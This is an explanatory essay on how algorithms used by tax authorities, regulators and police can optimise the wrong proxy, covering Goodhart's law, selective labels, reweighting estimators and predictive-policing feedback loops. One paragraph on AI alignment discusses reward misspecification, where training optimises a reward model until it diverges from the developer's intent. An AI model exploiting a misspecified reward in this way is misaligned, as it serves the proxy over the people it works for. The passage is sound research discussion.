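# When a public agency's algorithm maximises the wrong quantity: proxy objectives, changed goals and old data

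## What an agency wants, what it measures and what its algorithm maximises

Public agencies have more cases than their staff can examine. A tax authority can audit only a small share of the returns it receives, and an environmental regulator can visit only some of the sites it oversees. To choose among cases, agencies now often start with a statistical model that gives each one a score. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, name several American agencies that develop or deploy machine learning to point enforcement staff towards high-risk people and firms, including the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the federal tax agency), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Counts of such tools are rough. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a draft report for a federal body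 that advises agencies on procedure, cites 157 uses of AI across 64 federal agencies in 2020 and more than 1,200 in a survey two years later, though the later figure includes planned uses.

A model of this kind has to predict or maximise something that appears in a record. The policy goal, meaning the outcome the agency wants or the law is meant to bring about, is seldom recorded, so the agency substitutes a measurable quantity, called a proxy. If the proxy tracks the goal poorly, or stops tracking it, the algorithm can predict or maximise the proxy well while the agency fails to achieve the goal.

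### From the goal to the audit

In a simplified example, a tax authority's policy goal is compliance, meaning that people declare what they owe and pay it. The authority still has to choose what to prioritise. It might care most about whether the people it never audits will comply next year, since Karanicolas notes that the tax system as a whole depends on voluntary compliance. It might care about recovering money this year, or about treating rich and poor filers alike. It might also want to spare honest people an audit, since Engstrom and Ho point out that, in enforcement generally, defending oneself against an agency is costly even for someone the agency eventually clears.

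No database records compliance in this wide sense. One candidate proxy is the additional tax that audits bring to light. Another is the share of audits that lead to any adjustment to the return; the remaining share is called the no-change rate. These two proxies can rank the same returns in opposite orders. Suppose (the figures are invented) that return A has a 90 per cent chance of containing a $500 error and return B a 10 per cent chance of containing a $20,000 error. An authority that wants a low no-change rate audits A, while one that wants the most additional tax audits B, where the expected find is $2,000 against $450. If a letter costing $50 settles A, while B takes up $3,000 of an examiner's time, the expected net yield is $400 for A and minus $1,000 for B, so A ranks first again.

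A model learns from labels, which are the recorded outcomes of past cases. Even after a tax authority has chosen additional tax as its proxy, it will have several versions of that figure on file: the amount the examiner proposed, the amount left after any appeal, and the amount the taxpayer eventually paid. A model trained on proposed amounts will learn examiners' habits as well as taxpayers' errors. Labels also exist only for the returns that somebody chose to audit, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

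Then someone has to choose the objective, the quantity that the algorithm predicts or maximises. Using the same files, a programmer can set the model to predict the probability of any adjustment, which ranks A above B, or the expected amount, which ranks B above A. Smaller settings also matter. For example, a few enormous cases dominate the fit if the programmer penalises squared errors in dollars, but they count for much less if the programmer takes logarithms first. Whatever the settings, the model gives each return one score.

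The selection rule turns scores into a list of people to audit. It might take the highest scores overall, the highest in each income band, or everything above a threshold. It might also add some returns by lottery or let examiners remove names. The authority then acts, and its action can range from a letter requesting a receipt to an examination that lasts for weeks. The score predicts what an examiner would find, not what the audit would change, such as whether the person files correctly afterwards. The change an audit causes is its treatment effect, and the return with the largest predicted error may not be the one with the largest effect.

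Most of these choices look technical, and analysts far from the legislature make many of them. The measure of success also tends to be a proxy for the agency's goal. Karanicolas reports that a trial model which the Environmental Protection Agency developed with the University of Chicago improved the detection of hazardous-waste violations by 47 per cent. This is a real gain in detection, but it does not show whether less waste reached the ground.

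### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls his years as an adviser at the Bank of England, where he studied whether the demand for money could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. Estimates from 1970 suggested that it could, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broad measure called £M3, which also counted interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge. It also used the estimates as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates, and a new regime followed in 1971. Within a couple of years, broad money was growing far faster than the £M3 equation predicted, although the M1 equation still held. Between 1972 and 1974, Goodhart notes, such equations performed poorly in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always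 in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His 1997 paraphrase omits "tend to". The most familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later rephrasing by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

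The evidence covered only a few aggregates over a few turbulent years, and an oil shock and a burst of inflation could have upset any such equation. It is more persuasive because the targeted aggregates did worse than the others. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person text posted on a blog and apparently Goodhart's own, the writer concedes that the shocks would have done some damage anyway but finds it remarkable that the chosen targets fared worst. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 discussion paper of the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites later work by Andersen across several countries in which targeted aggregates again behaved differently from the rest. The reform of 1971 complicates the British case, because it freed banks to compete for exactly the interest-bearing deposits that £M3 counted and M1 did not. Goodhart himself attributes much of the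 breakdown to that competition, while critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, reached a view similar to Goodhart's in the 1970s. Campbell's law is that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The second effect is his addition to Goodhart's account. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department counts as solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, which corrupts only the statistic. They could also damage justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

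In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason why an equation estimated from past data can fail when policy changes. The equation summarises how people behaved under the old policy. When the policy changes, sensible people change their behaviour, so the equation's coefficients change too, even if nobody cheats. *Goodhart's law* describes this as the core of Goodhart's remark but finds the remark somewhat broader, because officials also respond to targets. Once they have announced a target, they have an incentive to show success, and may go easy on people they suspect of manipulating the figures. Under Lucas's argument, an analyst can still work out how people would behave under a new rule if the analyst has a model of why they behave as they do.

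*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies that idea to prediction models. A statistician fits a linear model to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it. The next cohort of people wants high scores, and each person can inflate any characteristic at a cost that rises with the square of the inflation. If a characteristic has weight *b* in the model and inflating it by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2, everyone inflates it by *b/c*, which adds *b*²/*c* to everyone's score. People therefore manipulate the most heavily weighted characteristics most. When everyone faces the same costs, the statistician can correct the scores by subtracting the total increase across all characteristics from the model's constant term. A rule that only ranks people needs no correction, since everyone's score has risen equally. When the cost depends on the percentage by which someone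 inflates a figure, as may be more realistic for financial statements, people with larger true figures inflate them by larger amounts, and the statistician has to shrink the weights themselves. Both corrections assume that the statistician knows the costs of manipulation. A tax authority, whose filers want low scores rather than high ones, would usually have to guess them. Even after the correction, people still bear the cost of manipulation that no longer gains them anything.

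### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the ways a proxy can fail. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, and who accepts every case in which *M* exceeds a threshold. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation causes the statistical relationship between *M* and *G* to collapse.

The simplest mechanism is regressional. If *M* equals *G* plus random noise, cases with a very high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and positive noise, so their *G* is on average lower than their *M*. This happens with any inexact metric. An education ministry that rewards the schools with the best test scores in a single year is rewarding luck as well as good teaching, and should expect those schools to do somewhat worse the next year.

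Extremal effects arise because extreme values of the proxy may occur in conditions where nobody has studied it. Sometimes the analyst fitted a curve that was accurate enough in the middle of the range but too simple to fit the end. Sometimes a different process operates there. For example, a tax authority may learn from ordinary returns that large deductions go with large errors, then find that the largest deductions belong mostly to people with genuine and very high medical bills.

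Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone within a fixed set of cases, whereas causal effects require the regulator to intervene. The regulator may act on a common cause of the metric and the goal, on a step between them, or on the metric directly. In each case, the old correlation no longer describes the new situation. Engstrom and Ho recount that Sunnyvale, a Californian city that the Clinton administration held up as a model of efficient government, changed the weights in its performance index when the index fell, and later abandoned the overall measure.

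In the adversarial case, other people pursuing their own aims cause the failure. They may exploit a metric they know the regulator will use, which is close to Campbell's concern. For example, filers who learn that deductions above a certain share of income trigger an audit can move some of their false claims to another line of the return. Or the regulator may pay people to improve the metric and produce what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a (possibly apocryphal) colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

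These mechanisms often operate together. The scheme is a set of simple models, and an agency could not run it as a test on its files. It shows that gaming, which tends to get the most attention, is only one of the ways a proxy can fail. A tax authority would still face regressional and extremal effects even if its filers had never heard of its algorithm.

### What a weak proxy costs

The size of the regressional problem depends on the correlation *r* between proxy and goal. Suppose the two are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and the average of one is a straight-line function of the other) and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean. If the agency selects the top 1 per cent of cases by proxy, the cut-off is 2.33. The average proxy value above it is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share selected, which is 0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67. A case's expected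 goal value is *r* times its proxy value, so the selected cases average *r* × 2.67 on the goal.

The gain on the goal is 1.60 standard deviations when *r* is 0.6 and 0.27, about a sixth as much, when *r* is 0.1. The agency sees a proxy figure of 2.67 in both cases, so a manager who looks at additional tax per audit, for example, cannot tell from that number which of the two authorities he is running.

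Measuring the goal in the selected cases would help, but the proxy's correlation with the goal is weaker there than among all returns, because selection narrows the proxy's range. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.6 among all returns becomes roughly 0.23 among the top 1 per cent, and 0.1 becomes 0.03. An analyst who saw 0.23 might therefore discard a fairly good proxy. Measuring the goal in a few hundred audits would be enough to tell 0.23 from 0.03.

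The bell curve is also a favourable assumption. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as the goal plus an independent discrepancy and examine what happens as selection becomes stricter. When both parts are normal, the correlation among the selected cases falls towards zero extremely slowly, and stricter selection keeps helping. When the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, stricter selection first raises the expected goal value and then lowers it, because the highest scores come from the largest errors. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99, an agency should not select a smaller share than the top 14 per cent, and to select the top 1 per cent safely it would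 need a correlation of 0.99995. Those figures do not apply directly to tax, because although adjustments probably have a long upper tail, the true amounts owed may have one too, and the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, the same problem is called reward misspecification. The developer's intent corresponds to the policy goal, and a reward model fitted to people's ratings of a system's answers corresponds to the proxy. Training then searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, which selects far more strongly than picking 1 per cent of a fixed set of returns. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise the results as three regimes,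 which depend mainly on the relative thickness of the tails. More optimisation keeps helping in the benign regime, becomes useless in the weak one and does harm in the strong one. They argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since nobody can write the true goal down or locate the breaking point beforehand, but this is not proved, because the proofs cover particular families of distributions. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes the effect of causal structure on the result as still a central question. A tax authority is in an easier position in one respect, because it can audit a random sample of returns thoroughly and estimate how well its proxy tracks at least the part of its goal that concerns tax correctly reported.

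### Four situations that look alike

An agency's algorithm can disappoint for at least four different reasons, which need different fixes. People tend to cite Goodhart's law whatever the cause.

The proxy may have been wrong from the start. Perhaps the largest adjustments came from honest disputes over ambiguous rules and had little to do with the evasion that the authority wanted to reduce. In that case, the authority needs a better proxy, because this one's correlation with the goal was already low when the authority adopted it. The authority could have found this out by studying the goal in earlier data.

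People may have adapted to the selection rule. In that case, the correlation was fairly strong before the rule took effect and fell afterwards, because filers or their advisers learned what triggers an audit. The fall should be steepest for items that filers can easily alter, such as self-reported expenses, and slight for wages that employers report separately. Retraining on newer returns helps only until filers learn the new rule.

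Circumstances may have changed on their own, as when a new kind of income appears or a recession alters who makes mistakes. The correlation falls in this case too, but it would have fallen without the score, so a neighbouring authority with no algorithm would see the same drift. This is not a Goodhart effect on Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because optimisation did not cause it. Newer data may be enough to correct the model. In practice, this kind of change can be hard to distinguish from adaptation. The £M3 episode had elements of both, and it happened during a change of regime that the authorities had brought about themselves.

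The goal can also change while the algorithm's objective stays the same. Suppose a legislature that used to care about revenue tells the authority to concentrate on evasion by people with high incomes, or to reduce the burden of audits on the poor. The old proxy may still track the old goal as well as it ever did, and the model may stay accurate and pass every routine performance check. Manheim and Garrabrant's framework does not cover this case because it assumes a regulator with a single fixed goal. Of the four cases, this one seems the easiest to repair, since the agency could keep the old audit files, relabel them with an outcome that matches the new goal, and retrain the model. Whether this works depends on coverage, the extent to which those files contain the kinds of return that the new rule would choose.

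## Theory: why a new objective cannot simply be fitted to old data

Five separate obstacles can prevent relabelling from working, and an agency may face several of them at once. An example with invented figures helps to distinguish them.

A safety regulator oversees 1,000 firms and can inspect 100 of them a year.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 800 | 200 |
| Chance that a firm is in violation | 50% | 20% |
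| Harm from each violation | 1 | 20 |
| Expected harm found per inspection | 0.5 | 4 |
| Inspections last year, under the old selection rule | 98 | 2 |

The regulator's old objective was to find as many violations as possible, so it inspected almost only small firms. The two large firms it inspected were chosen by lottery. The legislature now tells the regulator to concentrate on harm. Anyone who knew the figures in the table would move all 100 inspections to large firms and expect to find 400 units of harm a year, compared with 57 under the old rule. But the regulator does not know those figures and has only the reports from last year's 100 inspections.

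### The new outcome was never recorded

The regulator can relabel those reports only if they contain some measure of harm. If inspectors ticked a box marked "violation" and wrote nothing about how serious it was, a missing sign and a missing machine guard look the same on file. The regulator would then have to build the new label from something else, such as the fine, which is another proxy and may depend partly on how hard each firm's lawyers contested it.

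In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate choosing a proxy, which they call measurement, from training a model to predict it. Analysts usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes of cases held back from training. This checks only how well the model predicts the proxy, because nobody has the true outcome to compare with. Guerdan and colleagues recommend indirect checks, such as training a model on one proxy and seeing whether its predictions also track others. They also describe a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, who ask what would still worry an agency if it could predict the recorded outcome without error. Any worries that remain are problems of measurement, which a better model will not fix.

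An agency sometimes has to choose between a label that covers every case but is skewed and one that exists only for the cases it selected. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, discuss child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Staff want to know whether the child will come to harm. The records show whether each family was reported again, but people are more likely to re-report poor families and families of colour whatever the true risk. The records also show whether the agency removed the child from home, but only for cases it investigated.

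In the rest of the example, the inspectors did record harm.

### The old selection rule left no coverage

Each of the two large firms had an 80 per cent chance of being clean when the inspector arrived, so the chance that both were clean is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If both were clean, the relabelled file shows zero harm for both large firms. The model then estimates zero harm for large firms and about 0.5 for small ones, so the regulator keeps inspecting small firms. It finds about 50 units of harm a year when it could find 400. A routine accuracy check would not reveal the mistake, because the model's predictions are correct for the firms it selects.

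The estimate for large firms is unbiased. With probability 0.32 one of the two firms is in violation and the estimate is 10, and with probability 0.04 both are and it is 20, so it averages 4. But a sample of two firms is too small. If the lottery had drawn 20 large firms, the chance of finding no violation would have been 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, and a single violation would have put the estimate at 1, above the figure for small firms.

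The number of cases needed depends on how rare the outcome is. For a less than 5 per cent chance of seeing no violation, the regulator needs a sample of 14 firms if one in five is in violation, but 149 if one in fifty is. An agency that switches from common minor offences to rare serious ones therefore needs more cases than before, from the part of the population where its old rule probably supplied the fewest.

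A rule with a strict cut-off and no lottery would have left no large firms in the file. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that learn from trial and error, gives the general result. The data contain no information about what to do in situations that the best rule would reach but the old rule never did, and no algorithm can reliably improve on the old rule there. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, reports a related finding by Kilbertus and colleagues. An analyst can learn the best rule from the existing rule's data if that rule gives every kind of case some chance of selection, but if it is deterministic, as a cut-off on a score is, every later rule may fall short of the best one.

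Public agencies are unusually exposed to this problem because they see outcomes only where they audit or inspect. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting trade-off between using old information and gathering new information. An agency that relies too heavily on old information can miss a new kind of tax shelter, while one that gathers too much new information wastes inspections. They argue that many agencies already strike this balance without having worked out the trade-off.

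### Inspectors chose cases on information missing from the file

Now suppose that there was no lottery and that inspectors visited a large firm only after a worker complained. Of the large firms with complaints, 80 per cent were in violation. The relabelled file then gives an expected harm of 0.8 × 20 = 16 for a large firm, four times the true average of 4. More data of the same kind will not help, because 2,000 inspections that all followed complaints would also give 16, with greater apparent precision.

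The overestimate does not change the ranking, since large firms come first whether their expected harm is 4 or 16, but it does damage the regulator's plans. If 20 of the 200 large firms had complaints and 16 of those were in violation, the other 180 contain the remaining 24 violations, a rate of about 13 per cent and an expected harm of 2.7 per firm. A regulator that expected to find 1,600 units of harm from 100 large-firm inspections would find far less. The ranking can also be wrong once inspection time is taken into account. If a large firm takes ten times as long to inspect as a small one, the estimated harm for the same inspection time is 1.6, which is above the small firms' 0.5, but the true figure is 0.4, so the small firms should come first.

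Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding, which means that something missing from the data influenced both the choice of cases and their outcomes. It is common where people choose the cases. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of a social worker who hears things on the telephone that are never entered in the database, and a physician who sees test results that are not available to the model. If the regulator had recorded the complaints, the analyst could at least have compared firms that had complaints only with each other. The file would still contain no large firm without a complaint, so the regulator would have a coverage problem instead of a hidden bias, but it would know which firms were missing from the data.

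This kind of selection also distorts fairness checks. Coston and colleagues cite earlier work on consumer lending in which disparities between groups in the model's predictions were notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

### The agency's own action changed the outcome

Suppose the regulator wants to prevent accidents, and relabels each firm it inspected by whether it had an accident in the year after the visit. Foundries have a 30 per cent risk of an accident without a visit and a 10 per cent risk after one, because inspectors get the worst hazards fixed. Warehouses have a 15 per cent risk either way. Among the inspected firms, therefore, 10 per cent of foundries and 15 per cent of warehouses have an accident. If the regulator trains a model on these labels and visits the firms with the highest predicted risk, it will send inspectors to warehouses, where visits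 prevent no accidents.

Coston and colleagues describe the same error in child welfare. Investigation can lead to services that reduce the danger to a child, so families who respond well to services look low-risk in the records. A model that ignores the effect of investigation will screen out the families most likely to benefit from it.

The remedy starts with deciding which risk the agency needs to predict. An agency choosing whom to help or scrutinise needs to know the risk if it does nothing. Guerdan and colleagues contrast this with lending and bail, where the decision-maker needs to know the risk if the person gets the loan or goes free. The regulator could estimate the risk without a visit from accident records at firms it didn't visit, provided that those firms resemble the visited ones in every characteristic that affects both which firms it visits and whether they have accidents.

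This obstacle is smaller when the outcome exists before the agency acts. An audit cannot change an error on last year's tax return, though it may well change what the same person files next year. A tax authority can therefore more safely relabel old audits with the amount of the error than with the taxpayer's later behaviour.

### Firms had adapted to the old rule

Last year a small firm had about a 12 per cent chance of an inspection and a large firm a 1 per cent chance. The violation rates in the table reflect how firms behaved under those odds. If the regulator moves all its inspections to large firms, each large firm will face a 50 per cent chance, and some will commit fewer violations. The new rule will then have changed the behaviour that the old rates measured, as the Lucas critique implies.

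Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when using it changes the population it describes. Following earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, write the population as a function of the deployed model. They distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model has the lowest loss (the measure of prediction error) of any model on the population it produces, so retraining gives its owner no reason to replace it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the population that it would produce, and a stable model can be far from optimal.

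In the inspection example, the model's choice of firms may never settle. Suppose that violations at large firms fall from 20 to 2 per cent once inspections begin. The total harm from large firms drops from 800 units a year to 80, which is a success. But the expected harm found per large-firm inspection is now 0.4, less than the 0.5 for small firms, so a model retrained on the new reports sends inspectors back to small firms. If the large firms then relapse, the cycle starts again. The model maximises harm found as a proxy for harm prevented, but deterrence prevents harm while leaving less of it to find.

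### What reweighting can repair

Statisticians have a standard method for estimating how a new selection rule would have performed using data that an old one produced. Let *N* be the number of firms, *xᵢ* the information on file about firm *i*, and *Aᵢ* equal to 1 if the regulator inspected the firm and 0 if not. Let *Yᵢ* be the harm an inspection finds, *e*(*x*) the probability that the old rule inspected a firm with file *x*, and *π*(*x*) the probability that the new rule would. The importance-weighting estimate of the harm found per firm on the register is

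V̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *Aᵢ* × [*π*(*xᵢ*) / *e*(*xᵢ*)] × *Yᵢ*

Only inspected firms contribute, since *Aᵢ* is zero for the rest. Dividing by *e*(*x*) makes up for similar firms that the old rule left out, and multiplying by *π*(*x*) counts firms as often as the new rule would choose them. The average of *Aᵢ* for a given *x* is *e*(*x*), so if selection was unrelated to harm among firms with the same file, *Aᵢ* and the division by *e*(*x*) cancel on average and the estimate is right on average.

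In the example, the old rule inspected 2 of 200 large firms, so *e* is 0.01. A new rule that picks 100 large firms at random has a *π* of 0.5 for large firms and zero for small ones. Each of the two large firms in the file therefore gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. When the estimate is multiplied by *N* to give a yearly total, it is zero if neither firm was in violation, 1,000 if one was and 2,000 if both were. It averages the correct 400, but the estimate from any single year's file is far from that figure. If 20 large firms had been inspected at random, the weight would be 5 and the standard deviation of the estimate would fall from about 570 to about 180.

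If the old rule never inspected large firms, *e* is zero and the weight is 0.5 / 0, which is undefined. The inspected cases also include no large firms, so there is no *Y* to multiply. A program that skips the missing group and adds up the rest in effect assigns that group zero harm. If instead the two large firms were inspected because of unrecorded complaints, the formula runs without warning and gives an expected total of 2 × 50 × 16 = 1,600.

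A doubly robust estimate adds a model *m*(*x*) that predicts harm from the file:

V̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *π*(*xᵢ*) × { *m*(*xᵢ*) + [*Aᵢ* / *e*(*xᵢ*)] × (*Yᵢ* − *m*(*xᵢ*)) }

The estimate takes the model's prediction for every firm and corrects it using the weighted errors found among inspected firms. In large samples, it is accurate if either the harm model or the inspection probabilities are correct, and it often varies less than an estimate based on weighting alone. But it still needs the same two conditions: every kind of firm the new rule would pick must have had some chance of inspection, and there must be no hidden reason for selection.

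Suppose an engineer guesses that large firms have an expected harm of 5, which gives a starting total of 500. If the two inspected firms were clean, each has an error of −5 and a weight of 50, so the correction is −500 and the estimate is zero again. If the old rule inspected no large firms, there are no data to correct the guess, and the estimate stays at 500.

Other methods sacrifice some precision but need weaker assumptions. Coston and colleagues note that analysts who suspect inspectors used information missing from the file can still compare a new model with the current policy if they find an instrument, meaning something that affects who gets selected and has no other link to the outcome. A rota that assigns firms to stricter and more lenient inspectors might be one, but it helps only with the kinds of firm that at least some inspectors visit.

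Sensitivity bounds replace the single estimate with a range. With no assumption, the violation rate among uninspected large firms lies between 0 and 100 per cent, and their expected harm between 0 and 20. The analyst narrows the range by limiting how different uninspected firms can be. In the version with complaints, the regulator might assume that firms with complaints violate at most eight times as often as firms without. The violation rate among large firms without complaints then lies between 10 and 80 per cent, and their expected harm between 2 and 16. This range is enough to rank large firms first, unless they take ten times as long to inspect.

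Valdrighi and colleagues use a bound that can apply to cases the old rule never selected. They assume that the probability of the outcome cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the features change. Suppose that inspected small firms have 50 workers and a violation rate of 50 per cent, that large firms have 350 workers, and that the violation rate changes by at most 15 percentage points per 100 workers. The rate for large firms is then between 5 and 95 per cent, and their expected harm is at least 1. This is more than the expected harm for small firms, so large firms rank first even though nobody has inspected one. If the limit is 16 points, the lower bound on harm falls to 0.4 and no longer determines the ranking. The ranking therefore depends on the chosen limit, which, as Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge, cannot be identified from accepted cases alone when the old rule is a strict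 cut-off. In a supplementary experiment, they estimated the limit from a small group of randomly accepted applicants.

### Retraining keeps the errors that nobody checks

Retraining every year, as an agency probably would, does not correct the mistake in the example. The regulator estimates zero harm for large firms, so it inspects 100 small firms, and the next file contains no large firms. With no new evidence, the estimate stays at zero. An overestimate would last only a year. If the model had estimated 20 for large firms, the regulator would have inspected 100 of them and learned the true figure. Retraining on the model's own selections therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates.

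It can even be a reasonable gamble to stop accepting applicants too early. Wei analyses a decision-maker who faces a stream of identical applicants with an unknown success rate, gains from each success, loses from each failure, and sees an outcome only after accepting someone. If the decision-maker values future rewards less than present ones, the best policy is to accept applicants while the expected value of continuing is positive, and then to stop for good. This policy is more lenient at the start, when the decision-maker learns more from each outcome. Once acceptance stops, there are no new outcomes to correct the estimated success rate, even if it is wrong. If the decision-maker instead maximises the long-run average reward, without discounting, the best policies always keep some chance of accepting. An agency that expects to exist for decades resembles this second decision-maker, although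 annual budgets may push its managers to give more weight to the present.

The best-known studies of such loops concern predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol there, and the crimes they record enter the next forecast. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey, and compared this with police records. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the areas around two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the rest. They then used an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor, to produce a forecast for every day of 2011. The forecasts would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate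 of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

That result shows a model reproducing a skewed record. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran the year again, added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the additions into later forecasts. *To predict and serve?* reports that the algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to most crime being in the areas it was already targeting. The 20 per cent is an assumption, and a national survey may misjudge local drug use. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, points out that the study did not use any forecasts PredPol had issued to a police force. Lum later explained in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that the data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the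 article had described in simplified language.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that sending police where earlier patrols found crime can give a false picture of crime rates. They model two neighbourhoods as an urn with balls of two colours. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. If the neighbourhoods have identical crime rates, the mixture settles at a random value whose odds depend on the starting balls, so it does not show that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually goes only to the second neighbourhood. Both results hold even though the officer finds crime at the true rate wherever he goes.

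Ensign and colleagues then ran an urn model starting from Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, 609 in one and 379 in the other. Estimated drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7 per cent of the police, but the model sent 100 per cent there. Adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues' correction is a form of importance weighting. If police go to one neighbourhood 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in the first and 10 per cent of those in the second. With this filter, the simulated urns settled near the right shares, and forecasts from the PredPol algorithm fluctuated around them. The filter works only while every neighbourhood still has some chance of being visited. It also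 depends on discovered and reported crimes following the true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail where they do not. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. Districts where people reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

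In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with the older practice of hot-spots policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the period, but its bias grew faster, so the comparison might reverse in a longer run. In some versions, the loop concentrated police in white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. Feedback loops can evidently form without machine learning, and their direction depends on the records they start from.

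Field evidence is more limited. The Markup reports that PredPol's founders found in Los Angeles data that arrest rates for people of colour were similar whether the software or human analysts chose the areas. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not track where police concentrated after long use of the software. The trial helps show whether the software was worse than the analysts, who may have been using records with the same fault.

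Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the damage from retraining on selected cases has no general limit, even if nobody adapts. Their example is a lender whose applicants all repay. Nine-tenths of them have a feature equal to −1, and the rest have it equal to +1. The model has no constant term and a single weight, which can range from zero to some maximum *B*. When the model is trained on everyone, the best weight is zero. But with any positive weight, the lender accepts only the +1 group, and retraining on that group alone pushes the weight to *B*. Since *B* can be any number, the damage can be arbitrarily large. A model with a constant term could have correctly predicted that everyone repays, so the proof establishes only that such damage is possible with a crude model, not how often it occurs.

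Valdrighi and colleagues' experiments are closer to practice, though still simulated. Over 400 rounds, a lender trained a model on 100,000 applicants with credit scores based on real data, and saw repayment only for those it accepted. Adding data from earlier rounds gave almost the same performance as training on the latest accepted cases alone. The doubly robust method diverged, perhaps because a strict cut-off violates its assumptions. The method using bounds stayed closest to a model trained on every applicant's outcome, but in the main experiments the researchers gave it the correct limit on how fast repayment rates change. Its distance from that model rose from 0.212 to 0.282 when they set the limit 50 per cent too high, and fell to 0.159 when they set it 50 per cent too low, although the method then loses its guarantee.

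### Relabelling logged data in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In the offline version, the system cannot try actions itself. It learns from a log of situations, the actions taken in them and what happened next. If a researcher changes the reward, the log still correctly records what followed each action, so the researcher can relabel the data by calculating the new reward for every entry.

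The laboratory setting closely resembles an agency's in terms of coverage. The log corresponds to the inspection file, and the behaviour that produced the log corresponds to the old selection rule. In a typical laboratory task, however, the new reward is a known formula applied to recorded situations, nobody chose actions for reasons missing from the log, and a simulated maze keeps the same layout when the goal moves. Four of the five obstacles are therefore absent or mild, so researchers can study coverage almost on its own.

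Even there, much depends on which policies the data cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) distinguishes data that cover every policy the system might choose from data that cover only one good policy. Without the wider coverage, a system that picks the option with the highest estimate may choose one that has few samples and looked good by luck. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the same theory, describes the related danger of unrealistically high values for poorly represented cases. The usual defence is pessimism, which means ranking options by the lower end of a confidence interval instead of by the estimate itself. A pessimistic system can match any policy that the data cover well.

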